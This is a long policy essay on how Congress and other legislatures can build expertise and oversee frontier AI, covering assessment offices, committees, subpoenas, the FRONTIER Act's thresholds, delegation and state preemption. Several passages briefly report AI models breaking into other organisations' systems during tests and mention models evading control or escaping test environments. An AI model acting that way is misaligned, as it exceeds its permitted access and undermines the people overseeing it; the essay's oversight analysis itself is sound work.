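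The GAO team already has staff, and Congress is much less likely to close an audit agency with thousands of employees than a small separate office. But no board of members directs the GAO's technology work, so members may feel less responsible for using the results. The OTA model gives members that responsibility, but a hostile majority can cut its small, conspicuous budget. If Congress will spend only $6 million, it would probably get more from adding a two-week answering service to the GAO than from opening a new office that could not deliver the work expected of it.

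European parliaments have kept smaller offices going for decades. The European figures below are approximate.

| Body | Who directs the work | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1995 | Board of 12 members, balanced by party and chamber | About 200, with contractors | $22 million |
| Congressional Office of Technology (H.R. 10946) | Board from both parties; members can also ask directly | Not fixed | None stated; $6 million last requested |
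| GAO science and technology team | Head of the GAO, at Congress's request | More than 100 | Part of the GAO's budget |
| Germany, Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag | The Bundestag's research committee | About a dozen researchers | About €2 million a year |
| France, parliamentary office for scientific and technological choices | 18 deputies and 18 senators, who write the reports | Small secretariat | Part of the two chambers' budgets |
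| UK, Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Small team of advisers, with doctoral students on placements | Part of the two Houses' budgets |

The European Parliament has a panel of members for the same purpose, and the panel buys many of its studies from outside researchers. A research institute runs the German office under contract, so the Bundestag can draw on many more scientists than it employs. Transformer reports that Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared. The OTA often needed three times as long for a study. In France, members must know a subject well enough to sign the report, which suits a parliament that wants its members as well as its staff to have expertise.

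These offices are cheap partly because they attempt less. None of them could examine a frontier model in depth, and a short briefing cannot settle a dispute between a company and a regulator about whether a model is dangerous. Their funding can also be cut. The Danish Board of Technology, known for involving ordinary citizens, lost its state funding in 2011 and continued as a private foundation.

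### Permanent staff and borrowed experts

Congress fills part of the gap with fellows, technical specialists whom an outside body pays to work in a member's office or for a committee for a year or so. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship are the best-known programmes for AI. Fellows cost Congress almost nothing and know recent technology, and some stay in government afterwards. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that staff often come to him with no instruction except that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

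Some critics think the programmes have too many links to the technology industry. Funding from outside the industry raises a similar problem. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which has firm views on AI risk, was paying for fellows through Horizon. Fellows may still give honest advice, but members who disagree with it have reason to wonder who chose the adviser. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships are broadly useful but asks why Congress relies on outsiders to provide staff it could hire itself.

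Congress cannot match AI companies' pay, but it could narrow the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute has exemptions from civil service pay limits for this reason. Permanent positions would also help, because a one-year fellow may spend the first few months learning how a bill becomes law. A permanent analyst becomes more useful with time, and can remember what a company promised a committee three years ago and ask why it didn't happen.

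The one-year appointments in H.R. 10946 would work best if permanent staff chose the questions and signed the answers, while visiting experts contributed their knowledge of current models. The legislature should pay the visitors itself, disclose their previous employers, and keep them off questions in which those employers have a direct interest. Paying visitors costs more than accepting fellows free of charge, but the sums are small. The $6 million that the office's supporters want for it is about what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025.

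### Which committee should lead

In most legislatures, standing committees, which are permanent and have fixed subjects, do the main work on bills. They know their own fields, so a health committee understands how hospitals buy equipment and an armed services committee understands how the military chooses targets. They can also act immediately, as when Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation in September 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test. But no standing committee in Congress sees everything a frontier developer does, and a company can tell different committees different things without any of them noticing.

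A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. The committee can bring together members of several standing committees and build a specialised staff. In the United States, many select committees, such as the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the floor. Others, such as the Senate's intelligence committee, have fuller powers.

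A joint committee draws members from both chambers, so a company or agency has to explain itself only once, and the legislature pays for one expert staff instead of two. It is harder to create than a single-chamber committee because both chambers must agree. It also removes a safeguard, since the second chamber no longer independently checks for the first one's mistakes.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

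Congress has built a committee around a single dangerous technology once before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee to oversee the commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber in the same party. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The committee could therefore learn of important decisions while it could still affect them, instead of later in an annual report. In 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department a similar duty for its nuclear work.

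The committee could also write bills and send them to both chambers, which no other joint committee of its time could do. Its eighteen members often managed a bill in both chambers and then settled any differences between the two versions. They had staff with security clearances, and many members served for decades. Chet Holifield, a representative from California, served from 1946 until he retired in 1974. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote in their 1963 study *Government of the Atom* that it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

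A dispute in 1956 tested the committee's right to information. The commission's safety advisers doubted that engineers yet knew enough to guarantee the safety of an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. The commission refused to release their report on terms that the committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, would accept, and it allowed construction to begin. The following year Congress wrote the advisers' role into law and required them to publish their reports on reactor applications. Besides its legal right to information, the committee had needed someone to tell it that the report existed and the power to change the law when the commission withheld it.

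That 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, also shows why critics came to see the committee as the industry's promoter. Anderson and Melvin Price, another member, sponsored the act, which limited what nuclear companies would pay after an accident and had the government cover most of the sum. Supporters thought nobody would build reactors otherwise. The committee had already pressed for the hydrogen bomb and nuclear submarines, and many of its members wanted more reactors, sooner. Their influence in Congress grew with the nuclear programme. People worried about reactor safety had few other places to take their concerns, because other committees had little authority over the subject and could not see much of the secret material.

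Criticism of the nuclear programme grew in the early 1970s. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the two tasks to separate agencies. In 1977 it ended the joint committee and divided its work among standing committees, some of which had wanted a share for years.

Congress later gave its two intelligence committees the most useful part of the atomic committee's arrangement, the right to be kept "fully and currently informed." The law has placed this duty on the heads of intelligence agencies since 1980 and on the president since 1991. An AI committee could have the same right without having sole authority over AI. Standing committees could keep authority over uses of AI in their own fields, a different committee could handle funding for AI research, and the AI committee's members could serve limited terms. Limited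 terms would sacrifice some of the expertise that made the atomic committee effective, so permanent staff would have to supply it.

The precedent fits AI badly in one important way, because private companies build today's leading models. The Atomic Energy Commission was a government agency that owned the laboratories and the nuclear material, so a duty on the commission reached almost everything that mattered. A duty on agencies to keep a committee informed about AI would cover only what the agencies know, which is much less. That duty would be really useful to the committee only if companies had to report to an agency or to the committee itself.

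### The proposals of 2026

Two Democratic senators asked for a select committee on AI before the elections. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Senate's leaders on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján wanted the committee to hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the existing committees without replacing them. He argued that working groups had helped senators learn about AI but could not build expertise or sustain an investigation. His letter did not propose who should sit on the committee or exactly what it should cover, which were the points the chairs of existing committees were most likely to fight over.

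In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement in the contest for Senate Democratic leader and asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan on AI that would begin on the first day of the new Congress and include a select committee. Van Hollen supported the idea and called for a joint committee. Schumer's office promised an ambitious agenda developed with the incoming chairs, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

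The chairs were cautious. Ron Wyden, due to lead the Senate's finance committee, wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders, due to lead its health and labour committee, did not commit himself. Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the commerce committee, said that moving AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense". Chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their authority, but the objection is also reasonable if most harm from AI comes through its use in medicine, lending or hiring, because the committees that already know those fields are better placed to prevent it. The objection is much weaker for dangers that come from the models themselves.

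When Schumer won the leadership on 1 December, he had not said whether he wanted a new committee, as Lau and colleagues note. Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become speaker of the House in January, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and would hold 56 in the Senate, so their leaders had the votes to create a committee in either chamber if their own committee chairs accepted it.

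House members had in the meantime set up two weaker bodies, neither of which can compel anyone to speak to it. Jeffries launched a Democratic commission in December 2025 to develop AI policy. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* objected that the commission's members had received large sums from donors linked to the industry. In November 2026 members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to look into serious AI failures quickly.

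A workable compromise would be for each chamber to create a select committee covering frontier developers and the government's dealings with them, with seats reserved for members of the standing committees most affected. The two select committees could share technical staff and hold joint hearings, which would provide much of the benefit of a joint committee without requiring the chairs of standing committees to give up control of their bills. Each chamber could let its committee expire if AI progress slows. If progress accelerates, members would already have settled which committee is in charge.

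### Subpoenas and who controls them

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and its use in Congress depends heavily on which party has the majority. On 10 August 2026, 19 House Democrats asked the speaker to arrange hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Twenty-three members also wrote to Anthropic to complain that it had not released the relevant logs. The letter-writers were in the minority, so they had little power beyond making such requests. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* found no public reply from either chief executive.

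Democrats would gain the power to subpoena on 3 January 2027. On some House committees, the chair need only consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, according to *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (The Rio Times, 2026). The exact powers depend on rules that the House adopts on its first day. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promised inquiries, on subjects from chip exports to government surveillance. With so many inquiries, several committees may summon the same few executives, and perhaps none will follow up on the answers.

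A committee has limited means of making a witness cooperate. If one refuses, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also sue, but that may take years. An AI company has more reason to cooperate than a White House does, because it cannot claim the president's right to keep advice confidential and it wants good relations with whoever writes the next law.

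A majority that controls the legislature's inquiries can block any whose findings it would prefer not to know. Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. Congress or the UK Parliament could adopt a similar rule for AI. A minority might abuse it to harass companies, so the rule could limit each inquiry to a defined event, such as a model escaping from a test environment.

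British committees can summon people and papers but have no modern way to punish a refusal. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeatedly declined to appear before a House of Commons committee in 2018. That November the committee learned that the head of an American company suing Facebook was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. It ordered him to hand them over and published many of them, although a Californian court had sealed them. The order worked because he happened to be in London. A British law could instead make it an offence for a company that sells AI in the country to ignore a committee's summons.

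The European Parliament is weaker still, because it cannot compel private witnesses. In 2024 it withdrew the access passes of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend hearings on working conditions. Losing such access embarrasses a large company but does not seriously harm it.

### Classified and commercially secret material

Much of what a committee needs to know about AI is secret because it concerns national security or because companies protect it from competitors. In December 2026 House committees questioned the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about whether advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. Shortly before the interview, the Republican majority removed the Intelligence Committee from it. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that the decision angered Democrats. The Intelligence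 Committee's chairman feared that classified material would be disclosed by accident in an unclassified session, and Republicans promised a separate classified session. Democrats replied that nobody had yet formally requested one, according to *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (International Business Times Australia, 2026).

The chairman's fear was reasonable, because a witness can confirm a secret just by answering a question. But as a result, the members who knew most about the intelligence were absent when their colleagues questioned the witness. A committee with members and staff cleared for both kinds of material could ask its general questions in one session and then continue in a closed one.

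Companies also have reason to fear giving Congress their trade secrets. Congress does not accept commercial confidentiality as a sufficient reason to refuse a subpoena, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company would have little remedy if a member revealed its secret there. The British publication of Facebook's documents shows that the risk is real. A committee can reduce it by having staff read sensitive files in a secure room, without copies, and by letting the company object and then holding a vote before it publishes anything. It can also ask for less, because members judging whether a model is dangerous need the test results and the company's internal warnings far more often than the training method.

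Secrecy can also protect the committee from criticism. Few outsiders could check the atomic committee's judgement, because they had not seen the evidence. British ministers have a further advantage over Parliament's intelligence committee, because the prime minister can have material removed from its reports on security grounds. An AI committee should publish a report on every closed inquiry, with its conclusions, how members voted and what kind of evidence it withheld. An independent reviewer could check whether the withheld parts needed to stay secret.

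### What a small parliament can do cheaply

A parliament with a hundred members and a modest budget cannot build its own Office of Technology Assessment. It could start with two or three permanent analysts who follow the studies that larger parliaments publish and explain what the findings mean locally. Much of this work is free to use, and European technology assessment offices already share results through a common network. The analysts could also keep a list of academics who have declared their interests in advance and are willing to answer a question within a few days.

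Parliaments can also set up a temporary committee for a single task. Australia's Senate appointed a select committee on AI in March 2024. The committee heard evidence and, in November 2024, recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses, but in December 2025 the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws. A temporary committee cannot easily press a government that ignores it, so the parliament should name a permanent committee to take over its recommendations and question ministers about them every year.

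Small parliaments gain most from acting together when they face a large foreign company. In November 2018, members from nine countries, including Latvia, Ireland and Singapore, jointly questioned a Facebook executive in London. Mark Zuckerberg did not attend, and the members could not force him to, but each delegation heard the same answers and could compare them with what the company had told its own government. Parliaments could hold such hearings regularly with frontier developers, share the cost of technical advisers, and agree beforehand that a company that refuses one parliament must explain why to all of them.

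## Deciding what the statute fixes and what it delegates

Once a legislature has people who understand AI, it must decide which choices to write into law and which to delegate, giving another body the power to make rules or decisions within limits set by the statute. If it delegates nothing, its rules soon fall behind the technology, but a vague law lets an agency make policy that voters never chose it to make. Delegation therefore depends largely on careful drafting.

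Drafters must decide which value judgements the legislature keeps, such as how much risk the public should bear, and which technical terms an agency may update without a new law. For each of those terms, they decide whether the agency may tighten the rule, loosen it or do both. They also decide how the legislature can take back the power it delegates. Whether an agency may tighten or loosen a rule can matter as much as the value judgements, which legislators tend to argue about most.

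### What the FRONTIER Act fixes

The most detailed recent attempt in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the start of December the House had not voted on the bill, and Trahan was rewriting it. Unfinished bills expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will most likely have to reintroduce it under a new number. The July text still shows how each drafting choice works in practice.

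Under that text, Congress would decide what counts as a catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would probably fall outside the definition, even though the losses would total $2 billion. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

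Deciding how much of this risk is acceptable is a harder value judgement, and the bill delegates most of it. Under the bill, a developer has done enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion a year, with a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model passes on a simple average, though many voters would refuse the bet. The bill doesn't require a simple average and gives no rule for valuing lives, so in practice the decision would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the private verifiers whom that official licenses.

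Congress could keep more of this judgement by setting a maximum probability of disaster in the statute. Dutch flood policy does something similar, aiming to keep each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood at or below 1 in 100,000. But engineers can estimate that chance from long records of water levels, and nobody has comparable records for frontier models. A number in an AI law might therefore look more precise than the evidence behind it. Congress could instead require officials to publish the probabilities and values they used, which would at least let members see what risk officials are accepting on the public's behalf.

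The bill also fixes who has to comply. It covers developers once they train, or begin to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months for the developer and its affiliates together.

| Tier | Money over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
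| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that not every developer needs the same regulation. That is a good reason to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $3 billion would stay in the middle tier, even if its models were as capable as a top-tier company's. The sponsors changed the measure within seven weeks.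 Their June discussion draft used annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write three sets of regulations. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, another would govern the licensing of verifiers, and a third would define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The official would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments for each set. American agencies often take more than a year to write a single major rule.

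The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". The authority covers few subjects, but the official would decide a good deal within them. The bill lists what a safety framework must cover, including the developer's own risk thresholds and the security of its model weights. Only the regulations could stop a developer from covering every item while setting weak standards for itself.

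The decision about when a modified model counts as new is a good one to delegate, because nobody drafting the statute in 2026 can know what the right threshold will be in 2030. Developers revise their models often, so a test that counts small changes could require a new report every few weeks, while a looser test would let a company release a major improvement as a routine update.

The bill's deadlines matter less than what happens if the Under Secretary misses them. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks a year after enactment, even if the regulations were late. But very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take a client. A reluctant administration could therefore keep that requirement from taking effect by never issuing the licensing rules.

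Congress dealt with this problem in 1984, when it amended the hazardous waste law. Under the amendments, if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards by certain dates, companies could no longer bury the waste untreated. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency largely met its deadlines. An AI statute could likewise include a basic standard for verifiers that applies until officials write a better one.

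### A threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, and allows them to be raised but not lowered. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and chips. As efficiency improves, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so the evidence would often support a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set.

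Suppose that in 2026 a developer needs 10^27 operations to train a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Suppose also that better methods cut this requirement by two-thirds each year, which is close to past estimates for language models. The requirement falls to about 3.3 × 10^26 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. Early in the third year, a company could train a model with the same ability without qualifying as a frontier developer.

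If a model first needs *C* operations and that number falls by a factor of *r* each year, it drops below a threshold *T* after log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*) years. The table gives the result for *T* = 10^26.

| Operations first needed | Requirement halves each year | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 10^27 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
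| 10^28 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

Companies can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The bill's definition counts the operations used to train the small model and to modify it later, but it does not clearly count those that went into the large one. The drafters addressed distillation in the section on emergency orders, but not in the threshold. That section extends a restriction on one model to later models trained largely on its output.

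There are reasonable arguments for letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. As chips become cheaper, a fixed computing threshold may eventually catch ordinary models from universities and hospitals. Inflation also lowers the money thresholds in real terms. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 2046 would be worth about $550 million in today's money. Because the bill carries penalties of up to $1 million a day, members may well want a vote before officials extend it to more companies.

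Raising a threshold is also a serious decision. If the Under Secretary doubled the top spending threshold to $20 billion, a company that had spent $15 billion would no longer need a verifier. Companies would lobby for such increases, which are the only changes the official could make. A sounder clause would let the official raise or lower thresholds, with safeguards on whichever direction worried Congress more. It might, for example, let the official lower the computing threshold to as little as 10^25 operations after a six-month delay, and require a new law to go any lower.

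### How other legislatures keep hold of delegated power

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a computing threshold but lets officials adjust it and make exceptions. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission must amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and may add benchmarks. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, so a distilled model's small size would not by itself exempt it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

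The Commission makes these amendments through delegated acts, which are rules that supplement or change the non-essential parts of an EU law. The EU treaties reserve the essential parts for the legislature. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before it ends. Either body can revoke the power at any time or block a particular act within three months of receiving it. Either can also extend that deadline by three months.

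These controls are weaker in practice than in law. To block a delegated act, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, not just of those who vote. It can reject the act but cannot amend it, and not objecting counts as consent. Without staff who can tell whether a proposed threshold is sensible, members will probably not object. Even so, an amendment takes the Commission a few months to draft and the legislature up to six months to consider, which is much less than the 40 months the Act itself took.

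Article 112 also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is a long time between full evaluations even if AI progresses steadily, and far too long if it accelerates.

The UK has no statute for frontier developers, but one would probably follow the usual British pattern. Parliament passes an act that lets ministers fill in the details, and sometimes amend the act itself, through statutory instruments. Parliament almost never rejects these instruments, and the Commons last did so in 1979. The Online Safety Act 2023 shows how ministers can use this freedom. Peers changed the bill to allow, but not require, ministers to apply the strictest duties to small websites with dangerous features. On the advice of Ofcom, the regulator, ministers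 set thresholds that still required more than 7 million users.

Australia's parliament has more control over regulations. Either house can disallow most of them, which is a real risk for a government without a Senate majority. Most also expire after about ten years unless the government remakes them.

| System | Who can block a rule | Normal time to act | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
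| EU delegated act | Parliament or Council, acting alone | Three months, extendable to six | The rule takes effect |
| UK, negative procedure | Either House | 40 days | The rule stays in force |
| UK, affirmative procedure | Either House, by withholding approval | No general deadline | The rule does not take effect, or soon lapses |
| Australia | Either house | 15 sitting days to give notice | The rule stays in force |
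| United States | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | About 60 days for a fast-track vote | The rule takes effect |

### What American courts allow

Congress once had a similar power. Many statutes let one chamber cancel an agency's decision on its own, a device called the legislative veto. The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, to remain in the country, and the House voted to reverse them. The Court held that an action with that kind of legal effect must pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress therefore could not copy the EU's Article 97.

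The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast procedure for cancelling new agency rules, but the president can veto the cancellation. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own officials' rules, so nearly all the successful uses came soon after the presidency changed parties. Cancellation also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it. If Congress cancelled a threshold of 10^27 operations, officials might reasonably wonder whether they could set one at 5 × 10^26.

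Congress cannot easily take a power back, so it has more reason to limit the power when granting it. The Constitution requires only a loose limit. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle", and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for lacking one. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court voted six to three to uphold a system in which the communications regulator sets charges to subsidise phone and internet services. Congress did not have to set a numerical cap on the charges, because it had stated what the money was for and had limited the regulator to raising no more than that purpose required. The FRONTIER Act's threshold clause would probably pass the same test, since it states a purpose and lists factors to consider. But three justices wanted tighter limits, and drafters who want a law to survive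 until 2046 should allow for a future Court that agrees with those three.

Vague wording became a worse way to give agencies flexibility after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but now judges interpret the statute themselves. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts then check that the agency stayed within that grant and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act does this by directing the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. If the Act had left the phrase undefined, judges could have to settle an engineering question in any dispute over a retrained model.

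Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an old clean air provision did not allow the agency to move electricity generation away from coal. An AI official who stopped all large training runs under a general power to update safety frameworks would probably lose in court for the same reason. Congress therefore has to anticipate the largest powers an agency might need and name them explicitly in the statute.

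The doctrine can also restrain an agency that wants less regulation. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Judges do not have to accept the commission's reading of its own powers, and they may doubt that Congress settled such a large matter by implication.

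### Sunset clauses and review duties

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the United States, it can partly substitute for the legislative veto, because officials who want to keep a power must persuade Congress to renew it. Sunsets also suit a subject that lawmakers understand poorly when they write the first rules.

The June discussion draft had a fairly good expiry clause. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties, and its freeze on the broadest state powers, would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have lost their protection from state laws on the same day that safety advocates lost the audits, so both would have had a reason to negotiate. The July bill kept the duties and a narrower override of state law but dropped the expiry date. Some critics still attack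 the bill for a "three-year" freeze, which was in the draft but is not in the bill as introduced.

A useful law can lapse even when most members support it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme under which federal inspectors checked security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. One senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, so the programme expired and the inspectors lost their authority, although Congress had never decided that the plants were safe. An AI safety law could lapse in the same way during a budget dispute or after an election.

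Legislatures can also renew a law out of habit. The UK Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, then renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years until it passed permanent legislation. Members who voted against renewal risked blame for the next attack. After any serious AI incident, supporters of a power to regulate AI could likewise argue that anyone who voted against renewing it would be to blame for the next one. The EU's automatic renewal prevents accidental lapses but makes routine renewal even easier.

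To choose between these risks, drafters can ask what would happen if the legislature did nothing. If a duty to report accidents expired, officials would not know what was going wrong, so that duty should continue until members repeal it. Powers to override state law or to exempt companies from supervision are better suited to expiry, since members should have to justify them again. The June draft gave both kinds of provision the same expiry date. This created pressure to negotiate, but it also meant that the reporting duty could lapse if negotiations failed.

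If a duty has no end date, a review can serve some of the same purpose as long as somebody has to respond to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish a decision on the thresholds every two years, and Congress could ignore it. A stronger clause would require the Under Secretary to state which lower threshold the evidence supported, and require a committee to vote on that finding within 90 days. Chadha allows this because the vote would not change any rule, only commit members to a public position.

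The interval between reviews also matters, because over three years the time horizon of AI models would grow about 35-fold at the seven-month doubling rate and about 500-fold at the four-month rate. A statute can keep a fixed date for the full review and add an earlier review if AI reaches a signpost.

### Who may experiment

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, determines who may try out rules while nobody knows which ones work, though politicians usually debate it in terms of its cost to companies.

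Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the section targets frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules by asking to receive developers' reports and suing developers who break the rules.

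The word "new" is ambiguous and could easily lead to a lawsuit. It could mean obligations that a state adds after the federal law passes, in which case California's existing law would survive, or it could mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The bill doesn't assign anyone to interpret the word, so after *Loper Bright* the courts would. The bill also sets no start date for preemption, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. On the broader reading, California would lose its law before the federal one had fully replaced it.

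Part of the gap could be permanent for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The incident-reporting part of Section 9 covers any AI model and any company that builds one, not only frontier models. A state could not require the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to report losing control of it, and the federal law would not require a report either. Because the threshold can only rise, increasingly capable models could fall into this gap.

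The case for letting states legislate first rests on how little anyone knows. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), by EPIC's director, argues that states have led on privacy and online safety while Congress failed to act, and that no evidence shows AI companies cannot comply with state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. That same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast.

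Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answers that companies need one set of rules. At a debate that Keith reported on, he cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He added that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and may lead them to leave some states. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

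Schruers's argument is strongest for rules on everyday products. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws, which mainly affect a few companies with billions to spend and large legal departments. Complying with three similar disclosure laws would irritate these companies but wouldn't give them a reason to leave a state.

A better argument for national rules is that a state can't easily experiment with regulating frontier models without affecting other states. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so California's requirements may in effect apply nationwide, although people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislature. A state with lax rules also exposes its neighbours to danger. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wants states to keep most of their powers, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

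Colorado shows both the value of state experiments and the pressure on them. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on notices to the public, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the company xAI and the Justice Department. Arguably, the state corrected an early mistake faster than Congress would have, but the lawsuits may have influenced the change as much as any lesson from experience. EPIC objected that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

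Trahan's redraft would move some of this power back to the states. The outline she released on 19 November sets a federal floor, so states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Trahan will be in the majority in January and may go ahead without him, though a Republican president could veto the bill.

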